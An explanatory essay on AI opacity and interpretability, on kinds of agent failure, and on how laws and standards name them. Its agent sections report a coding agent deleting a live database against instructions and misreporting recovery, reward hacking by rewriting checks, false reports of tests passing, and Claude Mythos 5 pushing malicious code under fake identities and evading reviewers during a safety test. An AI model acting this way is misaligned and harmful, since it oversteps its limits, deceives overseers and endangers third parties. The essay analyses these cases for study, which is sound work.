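| Would a reader need training to follow it? | Hardly | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Is it too complex for experts to explain fully? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does an outside tester get only inputs and outputs? | Yes, at most | No | No | Usually |
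| Is its behaviour hard to predict? | For applicants, not for the bank | No | Often | Often |

The four systems cover every combination of secret or public and simple or complex, so disclosure and understanding vary independently. Publishing the bank's scorecard would solve the whole problem, but Alibaba has already published Qwen's weights and the model is still hard to understand. By the test of remedies, this difference supports the second step of the distortion claim. The argument that "the system is a black box, so its owner should publish it" is good when applied to the bank's scorecard but much weaker when applied to a language model.

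### Rudin's argument for simple classifiers

Rudin, a computer scientist, defines a black box as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the same definition. COMPAS is a black box only in the proprietary sense, because its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company released it.

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as parole, people should stop trying to explain black boxes and instead start with models that a person can follow. In this field, an "explanation" is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It cannot imitate it perfectly, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten.

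The imitation can also match the original's predictions for the wrong reason. For example, a program might predict arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce its predictions fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", but a judge who read that rule would believe something false about the program. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted its own model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Other explanations are too vague to help. Rudin shows maps of the parts of a photograph that mattered to an image classifier, and the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute".

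The rest of the argument is that simple models are often accurate enough. An algorithm called CORELS produced this complete model for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
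4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that makes the following sum as small as possible:

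> share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard in general, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

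### Objections to the argument

Companies object that they could not make money from a list of three rules. Rudin agrees and sees policy as the only solution, such as paying a lump sum for a model and then releasing it. Another objection is that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a good measure is hard to game dishonestly, since improving a credit score should make someone a better borrower. That reply is more convincing for credit than for spam, because a spammer who learned that exclamation marks count against a message would stop using them.

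Some people also doubt that simple models are accurate enough. Much of Rudin's evidence comes from structured data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the readable ones helped the team find errors in the data. Deep learning has a large advantage on images, though Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Rudin bases the statement that no high-stakes problem has yet turned out to need a black box on personal experience in a few fields.

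People can also know that something works without knowing how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it acts. But a good test result may not carry over to new conditions. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's illness, so its accuracy could fall in a hospital with other equipment. The aspirin example doesn't undermine the proposed rule, which bans a black box only when something equally accurate and easier to check is available.

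### Why the argument does not carry over to generative models

Rudin's rule applies only when an interpretable model can do the same job equally well. Such a model exists for predicting arrests, because the task has two possible answers and a handful of useful inputs. No known list of rules drafts a letter of complaint or summarises a contract nearly as well as a language model, so under Rudin's rule a language model would be permissible for those tasks however opaque it is.

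The argument does apply when someone uses a language model as a classifier. If a bank pastes an applicant's history into a chatbot and asks whether to lend, the task is a yes-or-no prediction, and a published scorecard might predict repayment as accurately. The bank could use the language model only to extract facts from the applicant's documents, have a clerk check those facts, and base the decision on the scorecard.

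The warning about explanations also applies to chatbots. When a chatbot gives reasons for its answer, those reasons are also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer.

### What researchers can now see inside a language model

The small units of a language model's neural network are called neurons, and each produces a number, its activation, for every piece of text. A neuron "fires" when its activation is strong. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding, because many responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Researchers therefore trained a second network to approximate the first using units that mixed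 fewer unrelated concepts, and studied that instead. As with Rudin's explanations, such a copy can differ from the original.

Research in 2026 has revised that view. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse as the units from the second networks, meaning that about as few are needed to account for what the model does. They used this result to trace chains of neurons leading from an input to an output.

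In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early examples. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing came from jobs that had grown in related directions. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

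In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure and the 90% come from different models and tools, so they do not measure a single trend. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" both in text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both, although the texts that make it fire seem to mix software with scripture. Shone and Dunlap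 found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts are spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.

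Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same rise in error for 23 open models of different sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons, so there are far more to follow when tracing one of its steps.

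### Understanding parts and predicting behaviour

A person who knows what each neuron does may still not know what the model will do. Similarly, someone can know the rule that halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds one, yet not know that 27 takes about eleven times as many steps to reach 1 as 26 does. In a language model, thousands of neurons contribute to each word, and each word then affects the next. Knowing that a neuron "fires on Colorado" is not enough to predict how the model will advise someone thinking of moving there.

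The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) declared in the headline *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. Cammarata's 99–100% figure is for the last layer of an image model, and the estimate for a language model is about 90%. Even a figure of 100% would cover only the model's components. Many readers who call AI a black box worry about what it will do, which the headline does not address.

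testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, sets the new results beside the field's original aims, which included explaining unexpected behaviour and anticipating it in models that do not exist yet. The same commentator points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs, though some of the work probably transfers.

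Knowledge of a model's components has already had some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to change the behaviour of open-weight models about as effectively as methods that need training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models after further training. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

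Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", training that is supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A tester who saw only the model's outputs could have concluded from its wrong answers that the knowledge was gone.

Two large teams have nevertheless stopped treating complete understanding as their main goal. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than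 earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models therefore became harder to monitor from the outside in 2026, even though language models in general became easier to understand neuron by neuron.

### "So nobody can control it"

This conclusion does not follow if the box is only secret, since the bank can change its scorecard whenever it likes. It does not follow from complexity either, because a developer can retrain a language model, filter its output or adjust its neurons without fully understanding how it works. A bank can also have a clerk read every letter the model drafts, a safeguard that depends on the clerk's attention rather than on knowledge of neurons. Ashby's textbook on control covered black boxes.

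Opacity makes it less certain that a control will keep working in new conditions. A company that tested an "unlearned" model only from the outside might release it in the mistaken belief that no user could extract the hazardous knowledge. People should therefore not rely on output tests alone when a failure would be serious. Opacity is a reason to add safeguards, and sometimes not to use the system, but it doesn't mean that control is impossible.

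### "So nobody is responsible"

This inference is mistaken because people can know who chose to use a system without knowing why it failed. If the bank's secret scorecard turns down a good borrower, it is still clear that the bank chose the points and the threshold. Language models are a harder case, because nobody chose the particular false sentence. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot predict the machines' behavior well enough to be fairly blamed for it.

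Matthias's argument has some force when nobody could have expected that kind of error, but many errors are of a kind that developers do expect. For example, developers know that their models will state some false birthdays, even if they cannot tell which ones. They can be responsible for releasing a system with known faults without being able to explain each mistake, much as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without understanding the dog's brain.

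Opacity makes it harder to prove fault, and it can protect people who ought to answer for a decision. Rudin observes that companies that profit from black boxes are not necessarily responsible for the quality of individual predictions, so they have less reason to be careful. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality figures from BreezoMeter in place of the US Environmental Protection Agency's index. BreezoMeter's secret model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin expects that the public will never learn how the model went wrong, but it was clear that BreezoMeter had built it and Google had shown its figures to the public.

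## Failures of AI agents and the words used for them

When a secret model rated smoky Californian air as ideal for outdoor activities, people who saw the rating still had to decide whether to go out. An AI agent can act on its own errors by running code, deleting files or sending messages, often without anyone approving each action, so its failures include harmful acts as well as false statements.

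An agent's mistakes can also build up. If it takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it finishes without a mistake only about 61% of the time. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, which improves the odds, but they can also carry a mistake forward. On long tasks, the model regularly replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. If the summary contains a false detail, the model's later work relies on it.

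### Four kinds of agent failure

Suppose a library asks a coding agent to repair the program that calculates its fines. The agent might falsely claim that the program needs a software package called "finecalc". The model has made up a plausible name, much as a chatbot might guess a person's birthday. But the agent may also act on the mistake and try to install the package. The installation usually fails because no such package exists. If a criminal has published malicious code under that name, however, the agent will run it on the library's computer.

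The agent might instead do something harmful, such as deleting the list of unpaid fines while clearing temporary files. Every sentence it wrote could be true, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. Backups would help, as would a rule that stops the agent from deleting anything outside its own folder.

An agent might also misreport its own actions. Programmers write tests, small programs that check whether a larger one works, and the agent might report that all the tests passed when it never ran them. This misleads the person who would otherwise have caught the agent's other mistakes. The remedy is to read the computer's log of what ran instead of the agent's account.

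Finally, an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal. The library tells it to raise the program's score on an automatic check, and the agent rewrites the check so that every answer counts as right. The score goes up, but the fines are still wrong. The agent may openly describe what it did. Researchers call exploiting such loopholes "reward hacking". More knowledge would not prevent it, and a more capable agent may find more loopholes.

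### How "hallucination" was extended to agents

Researchers have applied the word "hallucination" to several of these failures. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents, collects cases from earlier work in which agents refer to objects and actions that don't exist, invent buttons, or wrongly assume that a step succeeded. It counts an action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the record of the agent's earlier actions, or what the agent observes.

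Applying the word "hallucination" to agents is a natural extension of the older research on summaries. An agent that clicks on a button that isn't there is unfaithful to the page, just as a summary that mentions three schools is unfaithful to an article that mentions two. But an agent that ignores an instruction is also unfaithful to it, even if it understood the instruction. A single hallucination rate could therefore combine misread screens with disobedience, and a developer who saw the rate fall would need to know which had become less common.

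The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) covers still more. It divides an agent into internal states and external behaviours, sorts hallucinations by the stage of the work at which they occur, and lists 17 underlying causes and ten general approaches to reducing hallucinations. By the test of remedies, so many causes and approaches suggest that the word "hallucination" has merged different failures, although a single approach may work against several causes. The survey's subdivisions also show that researchers can use a broad word and still distinguish the failures it covers.

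*MIRAGE-Bench* describes agent hallucinations as unpredictable and variable from run to run, which makes them hard to trace to a cause. That description fits an agent that invents a button much better than one that works around the same obstacle in run after run.

### The deletion of a database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. He wrote on X that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that the data could not be restored. He restored it himself. Lemkin also complained that the agent had filled the application with invented people and lied about a test.

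When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". News stories repeated the word, but it was weak evidence about the cause, as is any reason a model gives for its own output. Panic is a state that affects what a person does next, and nobody had shown that the agent was in such a state.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate the database developers experiment on from the live one, and offer a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These remedies work equally well whether the agent panicked, lied or misread an empty result. The false claim about restoring the data is harder to deal with. The right remedy depends on whether the model lacked information about Replit's backups or had it and contradicted it, and the published exchange does not show which happened.

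### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models a security exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test in 10 of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in nine of its 43 runs.

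In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods, failed, and then submitted malicious code to a public software project whose developers were not involved in the exercise. It posed as a human when writing to them and created a second identity to vouch for the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

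Both incidents involved several of the four kinds of failure:

| | Replit, July 2025 | UK AISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Invented people in the data | Reasoning that the maintainer was simulated |
| Harmful act | Deleted the live database | Submitted malicious code to a real project |
| False report about an act | Wrote that the deletion could not be undone | Called the malicious code an honest mistake |
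| Wrong goal | No clear sign | Pursued the assigned goal by means outside the task |

The words used for the second incident describe different parts of it. The institute's word, "unsanctioned", which the AI Incident Database also used in *Incident 1633*, refers to what the testers had permitted and implies nothing about the mechanism. "Hacking", in the headline of Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), describes the act. Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", which implies that the model misled people and could have done otherwise. The Scientific American headline on Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* put "rogue" in quotation marks. That word suggests an agent with aims of its own, but UK AISI concluded that the agent had acted to complete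 its assigned task and that the deception was a by-product.

### What it would take to call it a lie

Lying is usually defined as stating something the speaker believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Investigators cannot look up what a model believes, so they have to infer it. In the Mythos 5 case, UK AISI and Anthropic both did this by replaying the incident with simulated tools.

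Investigators can begin by running the model again. An agent that names a different non-existent package each time is probably guessing. Repeating the same false claim suggests that it isn't guessing, but doesn't by itself show deceit, because a model also repeats a well-learned myth. The direction of the errors is better evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Mythos 5 and other models whether a project's maintainer was a real person. They collected 15 types of clearly invalid argument from the answers, all of which favoured the false conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

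The most common argument, which appeared in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI. But many human programmers keep such a file. Another argument, in 34% of answers, was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This is circular, because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning shaped by a convenient conclusion, and they think the motive was probably to finish the task.

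Investigators can also question the model separately from its task. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. For each version, they let the model continue the task and also asked a copy of it directly whether attacking would harm someone.

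After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Most of the other models tested also showed a gap between their answers and their actions, but its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

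The copy of Mythos 5 that answered the question was not doing the task, so its answer does not prove that the model knew the truth and ignored it. A model may apply what it has learned about harm when someone asks about harm but fail to apply it 20 hours into a difficult exercise, and such a failure does not necessarily involve lying. Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation of this type and say they would need details of the model's training to test it.

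Finally, investigators can read the model's recorded reasoning, the text it writes before it acts. Depending on the model, this reasoning explicitly mentioned harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the replays in which models attacked. In many attacks, the models never mentioned such harm, which is closer to carelessness than to deceit. The reasoning can also mislead investigators. In July 2026, Anthropic described three similar incidents from its own tests as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. In September, it withdrew that description and said it should not have inferred what Claude believed only from what Claude said it believed.

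Anthropic's second analysis used more methods. In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious code to a public library of software packages while saying that its environment was simulated. When the investigators showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Readings of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

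In the same analysis, a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, made what looks more like a mistake. It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the task. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is good evidence that it had acted out of ignorance, but Anthropic still called the behaviour reckless because Opus 4.7 almost never checked its assumption.

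These methods support different descriptions of two false statements Mythos 5 made in the UK AISI test. It wrote in its own reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. It told nobody else this, and investigators have several explanations for it, so "lie" is a poor description and "biased reasoning" is a better one. It also told the reviewers that the malicious code was an honest mistake. That statement comes much closer to a lie, because Mythos 5 wasn't missing any information. It had written the code to be malicious and then tried to add it again.

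Even in this case, there is an argument that the model did not lie. If it treated the reviewers as characters in an exercise, misleading them was more like bluffing at cards, which most people do not count as lying. The replays weaken this argument, because Mythos 5 kept attacking in conditions in which it said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The argument still has some force, because the copy that continued the attack often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated.

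### The case against intentional words

Some people would avoid words such as "lied", "believed" and "motivated" for machines altogether. Pantsar and Fabry objected to "bullshit" because it implies that a chatbot has an agenda, and the same objection applies to "dishonesty". A model also gives different answers in different contexts, as the replays showed, so it can be unclear which answer expresses its belief. These words can do practical damage too. Anthropic's withdrawn description made a claim about belief based on the model's own words, which made the incidents look like a fault in the test set-up alone.

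Words that imply intent can also draw attention away from what people did. UK AISI acknowledged that its choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. It had left internet access on, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had given faulty instructions in some runs. A reader who learns only that an agent "went rogue" may not ask about any of this.

The best argument for intentional words is that they help people predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Someone who treated Mythos 5 as trying to get its code accepted would have expected a new excuse or a new identity once the reviewers objected, while someone who thought it was producing random errors would have expected it to stop or do something irrelevant. The model gave an excuse,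 and the institute found that it also considered adopting a new identity.

Dennett's argument supports "it was trying to get the code accepted" better than "it lied", because predicting an agent's behavior requires attributing a goal to it, but not guilt or awareness. A plain description of what the agent did can often give the same information. "The agent told reviewers the code was a mistake and then submitted it again" is as useful to a software maintainer as "the agent lied", and a writer can use it without settling what the model believed. Because such descriptions are longer, headlines will probably keep using "lied".

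In the original run, the model's summary of its work used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral, more accurate wording in every replay, and Mythos 5 still attacked. The misleading words may have contributed to the original incident, but the behaviour did not require them.

### Two opposite mistakes about risk

People can misjudge the risk by treating goal-directed misconduct as random error. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad code. A random error is submitted once and gets past the reviewer 10% of the time. An agent that tries again after each refusal has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Mythos 5 was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

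Goal-directed misconduct can also become more common as systems improve, whereas people tend to expect errors to become rarer. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. The rate was 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 7% for the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable still. It was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 60% for the more capable Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 might still attack if the practical obstacles were smaller, because its reasoning mostly cited those obstacles when it held back.

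The trend did not continue in newer Claude models. Opus 5 attempted delivery in 1% of exercises, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that these models also showed much more awareness that they might be in a test, so they may behave worse when they do not suspect one.

Misjudging the kind of failure can weaken safeguards too. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the software library incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that only looks for admitted bad intentions will miss an agent whose reasoning describes its actions as harmless.

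The opposite mistake is to treat random error as deceit. Suppose the library's agent runs its tests in the wrong folder, which contains no tests, and the log shows "0 failures". The agent reports that the tests passed. A manager who calls this a lie may demand a more honest model, but the agent needs a log that shows how many tests ran. If the model repeats the report from the same log, the manager may also decide that it is stubborn.

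Treating errors as deceit can also suggest a larger plan than the evidence supports. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. UK AISI's incident was worse in some respects, since one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, but those messages were also meant to help complete the exercise. An observer who assumed a hidden plan against humans would look for one and might miss the more ordinary problem of an agent that kept trying instead of accepting failure.

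The judgement is harder still when a model recognises that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of the simulated exercises that its tools' results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, but the 32% does not show how often it would knowingly harm real people.

When the diagnosis is uncertain and the possible harm is serious, it is safer to plan for goal-directed misconduct. Limited permissions, backups and human review also protect against random errors, whereas rerunning an agent does little against one that keeps trying. The diagnosis still matters for choosing how to retrain a model. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic replayed the UK AISI incident from early points and that Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. After Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be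 harmed, the figure fell to 13%. Once the attack was well under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% after edits that made clear the developers were real. If this pattern is general, training a model to consider possible harm before it acts would be more useful than training it to know more facts.

### Do hallucination rates predict harmful acts?

A company choosing an agent may look at published hallucination rates, because they are easy to find. For three models, it is possible to set the rates from Artificial Analysis' factual test beside the results of Järviniemi and colleagues:

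| | Hallucination rate | Attempted to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol but attempted the attack more than four times as often. Opus 5.5 had nearly the same hallucination rate as GPT-6 Astra and made no attempts. Three models are too few to show how the two measures are related in general, and Opus 5.5's hallucination rate comes from a later version of the factual test. Awareness of testing also makes the last column uncertain. Still, the comparison shows that a buyer cannot infer a low rate of harmful acts from a low hallucination rate.

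Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, shows the same pattern. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's safety document, reports large reductions in hallucinated inputs and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model to date, meaning the one that most reliably acted as intended. Yet Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountain guide, whom climbers hire for more dangerous routes. Similarly, a model that makes fewer mistakes can still do more damage because people trust it with riskier tasks.

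Direct tests of behaviour have not reliably predicted harmful acts either. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 later attempted the attack in 60% of the institute's exercises, and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more room. Anthropic has since added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

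Hallucination rates do have some bearing on harmful acts that begin with a false belief. An agent that invents fewer package names will try to install fewer packages that don't exist, and one that identifies which folder holds temporary files is less likely to delete the library's records of unpaid fines. Even for these acts, a test of factual questions is an indirect guide, because an agent can look in the folder before deleting anything. A buyer would learn more by giving the agent a copy of the library's files and seeing whether it checks a folder's contents before deleting them.

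## Failure words in laws, standards and courts

Lawmakers and standards bodies write rules for systems they have not seen, so they depend more on definitions than does a library that can watch an agent work on a copy of its files before trusting it with the originals. A failure word in an official text may refer to an outcome, a cause or only a suspicion, and the people who have to comply will look for whichever one the text describes.

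### NIST's "confabulation"

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide for companies from the US standards agency NIST, describes twelve risks of generative AI. One is confabulation, which NIST defines by its outcome, as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. A longer passage also includes output that departs from the prompt or other input, or contradicts what the system produced earlier.

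This seems to cover some true statements as well as the library chatbot's false answers. An example is a correct remark about a storm that a summary adds to the original article. A wrong answer given hesitantly falls outside the main definition.

NIST then attributes all of this to a single cause, that generative models imitate the statistics of their training data. The explanation is sound, but it applies equally to true answers, so it is little help in choosing a remedy. NIST's example is a faulty summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. In that case, the hospital should compare summaries with the records. A manager who concluded from the definition that the model lacked knowledge might instead buy one with more medical training, which could still misread the same record.

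NIST explains in a footnote why it chose the word "confabulation". Some commenters had pointed out that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, which NIST counts as a risk in itself. The footnote doesn't explain why "confabulation" would avoid this problem, and doctors use that word for a human symptom too. In another footnote, NIST acknowledges that invented content can be desirable in images, audio and video, which is close to what Baker and Kanade meant by "hallucinated" pixels.

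### Bias by source and bias by effect

Two years earlier, NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) had drawn finer distinctions within "bias", sorting biases by source. Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, and need not involve conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias comes from samples that don't represent the population. Human bias comes from mental shortcuts, including those of people who read a system's output. A chart divides the three into about fifty named biases.

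Suppose a bank's loan program turns down too many people from one district. If the training data include hardly anyone from there, the bank should collect more. If the data are plentiful but record decades in which banks refused to lend there, more of the same data will repeat the pattern, and the bank has to change what it asks the program to predict. If the program is sound but loan officers overrule it only when it approves people from that district, the bank has to address the officers' decisions. Defining bias by its source helps because each remedy would fail in the other two cases. Schwartz and colleagues warn that organisations tend to choose technical fixes whatever the source, and that making people aware of their biases does not ensure that they can control them.

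This guide is also voluntary. Binding American discrimination law starts from how people are treated or what happens to them. Schwartz and colleagues added a section on this law after commenters said that nobody could discuss bias in AI without it. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a policy neutral on its face harms one group disproportionately.

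Under a federal guideline on hiring, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. If a program shortlists 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the program fails the test. If it shortlisted 40 women, it would just pass. Regulators and courts have no uniform measure of unlawful bias, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a difference must be large enough to matter in practice or only unlikely to be due to chance.

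Disability law shows how a group measure can lead to the wrong remedy. A program that scores recorded interviews might give disabled and non-disabled applicants the same average score, yet reject a man with a stammer because of how he speaks. Balancing the averages would not help him, because he needs another way to take the interview.

NIST's 2024 guide is less careful. Its category "harmful bias or homogenization" combines stereotypes, worse performance in some languages, and output that is too uniform, such as pictures in a repetitive style. In a footnote, NIST does acknowledge that calling a disparity harmful requires a baseline, a difficulty that many uses of "bias" hide. NIST therefore chose examples in which the system leaves someone worse off than they would have been without AI.

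### The EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not use the word "hallucination". It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. This duty concerns the outcome, so it applies to both classifiers and generative models, whatever mechanism produces the error. It probably does not cover the library's chatbot, because it applies only to high-risk systems. For such a chatbot, the Act mainly requires that people know they are dealing with a machine, which does not correct the opening times it gives.

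The EU AI Act does not define "bias" and uses the word in several senses. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also guard against systems that keep learning from their own biased output. Human overseers must be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on machines. Lawyers are unlikely to confuse these senses, because each carries its own duty. The greater risk is that a provider treats bias as a fault in the data alone, since the most detailed duty applies there.

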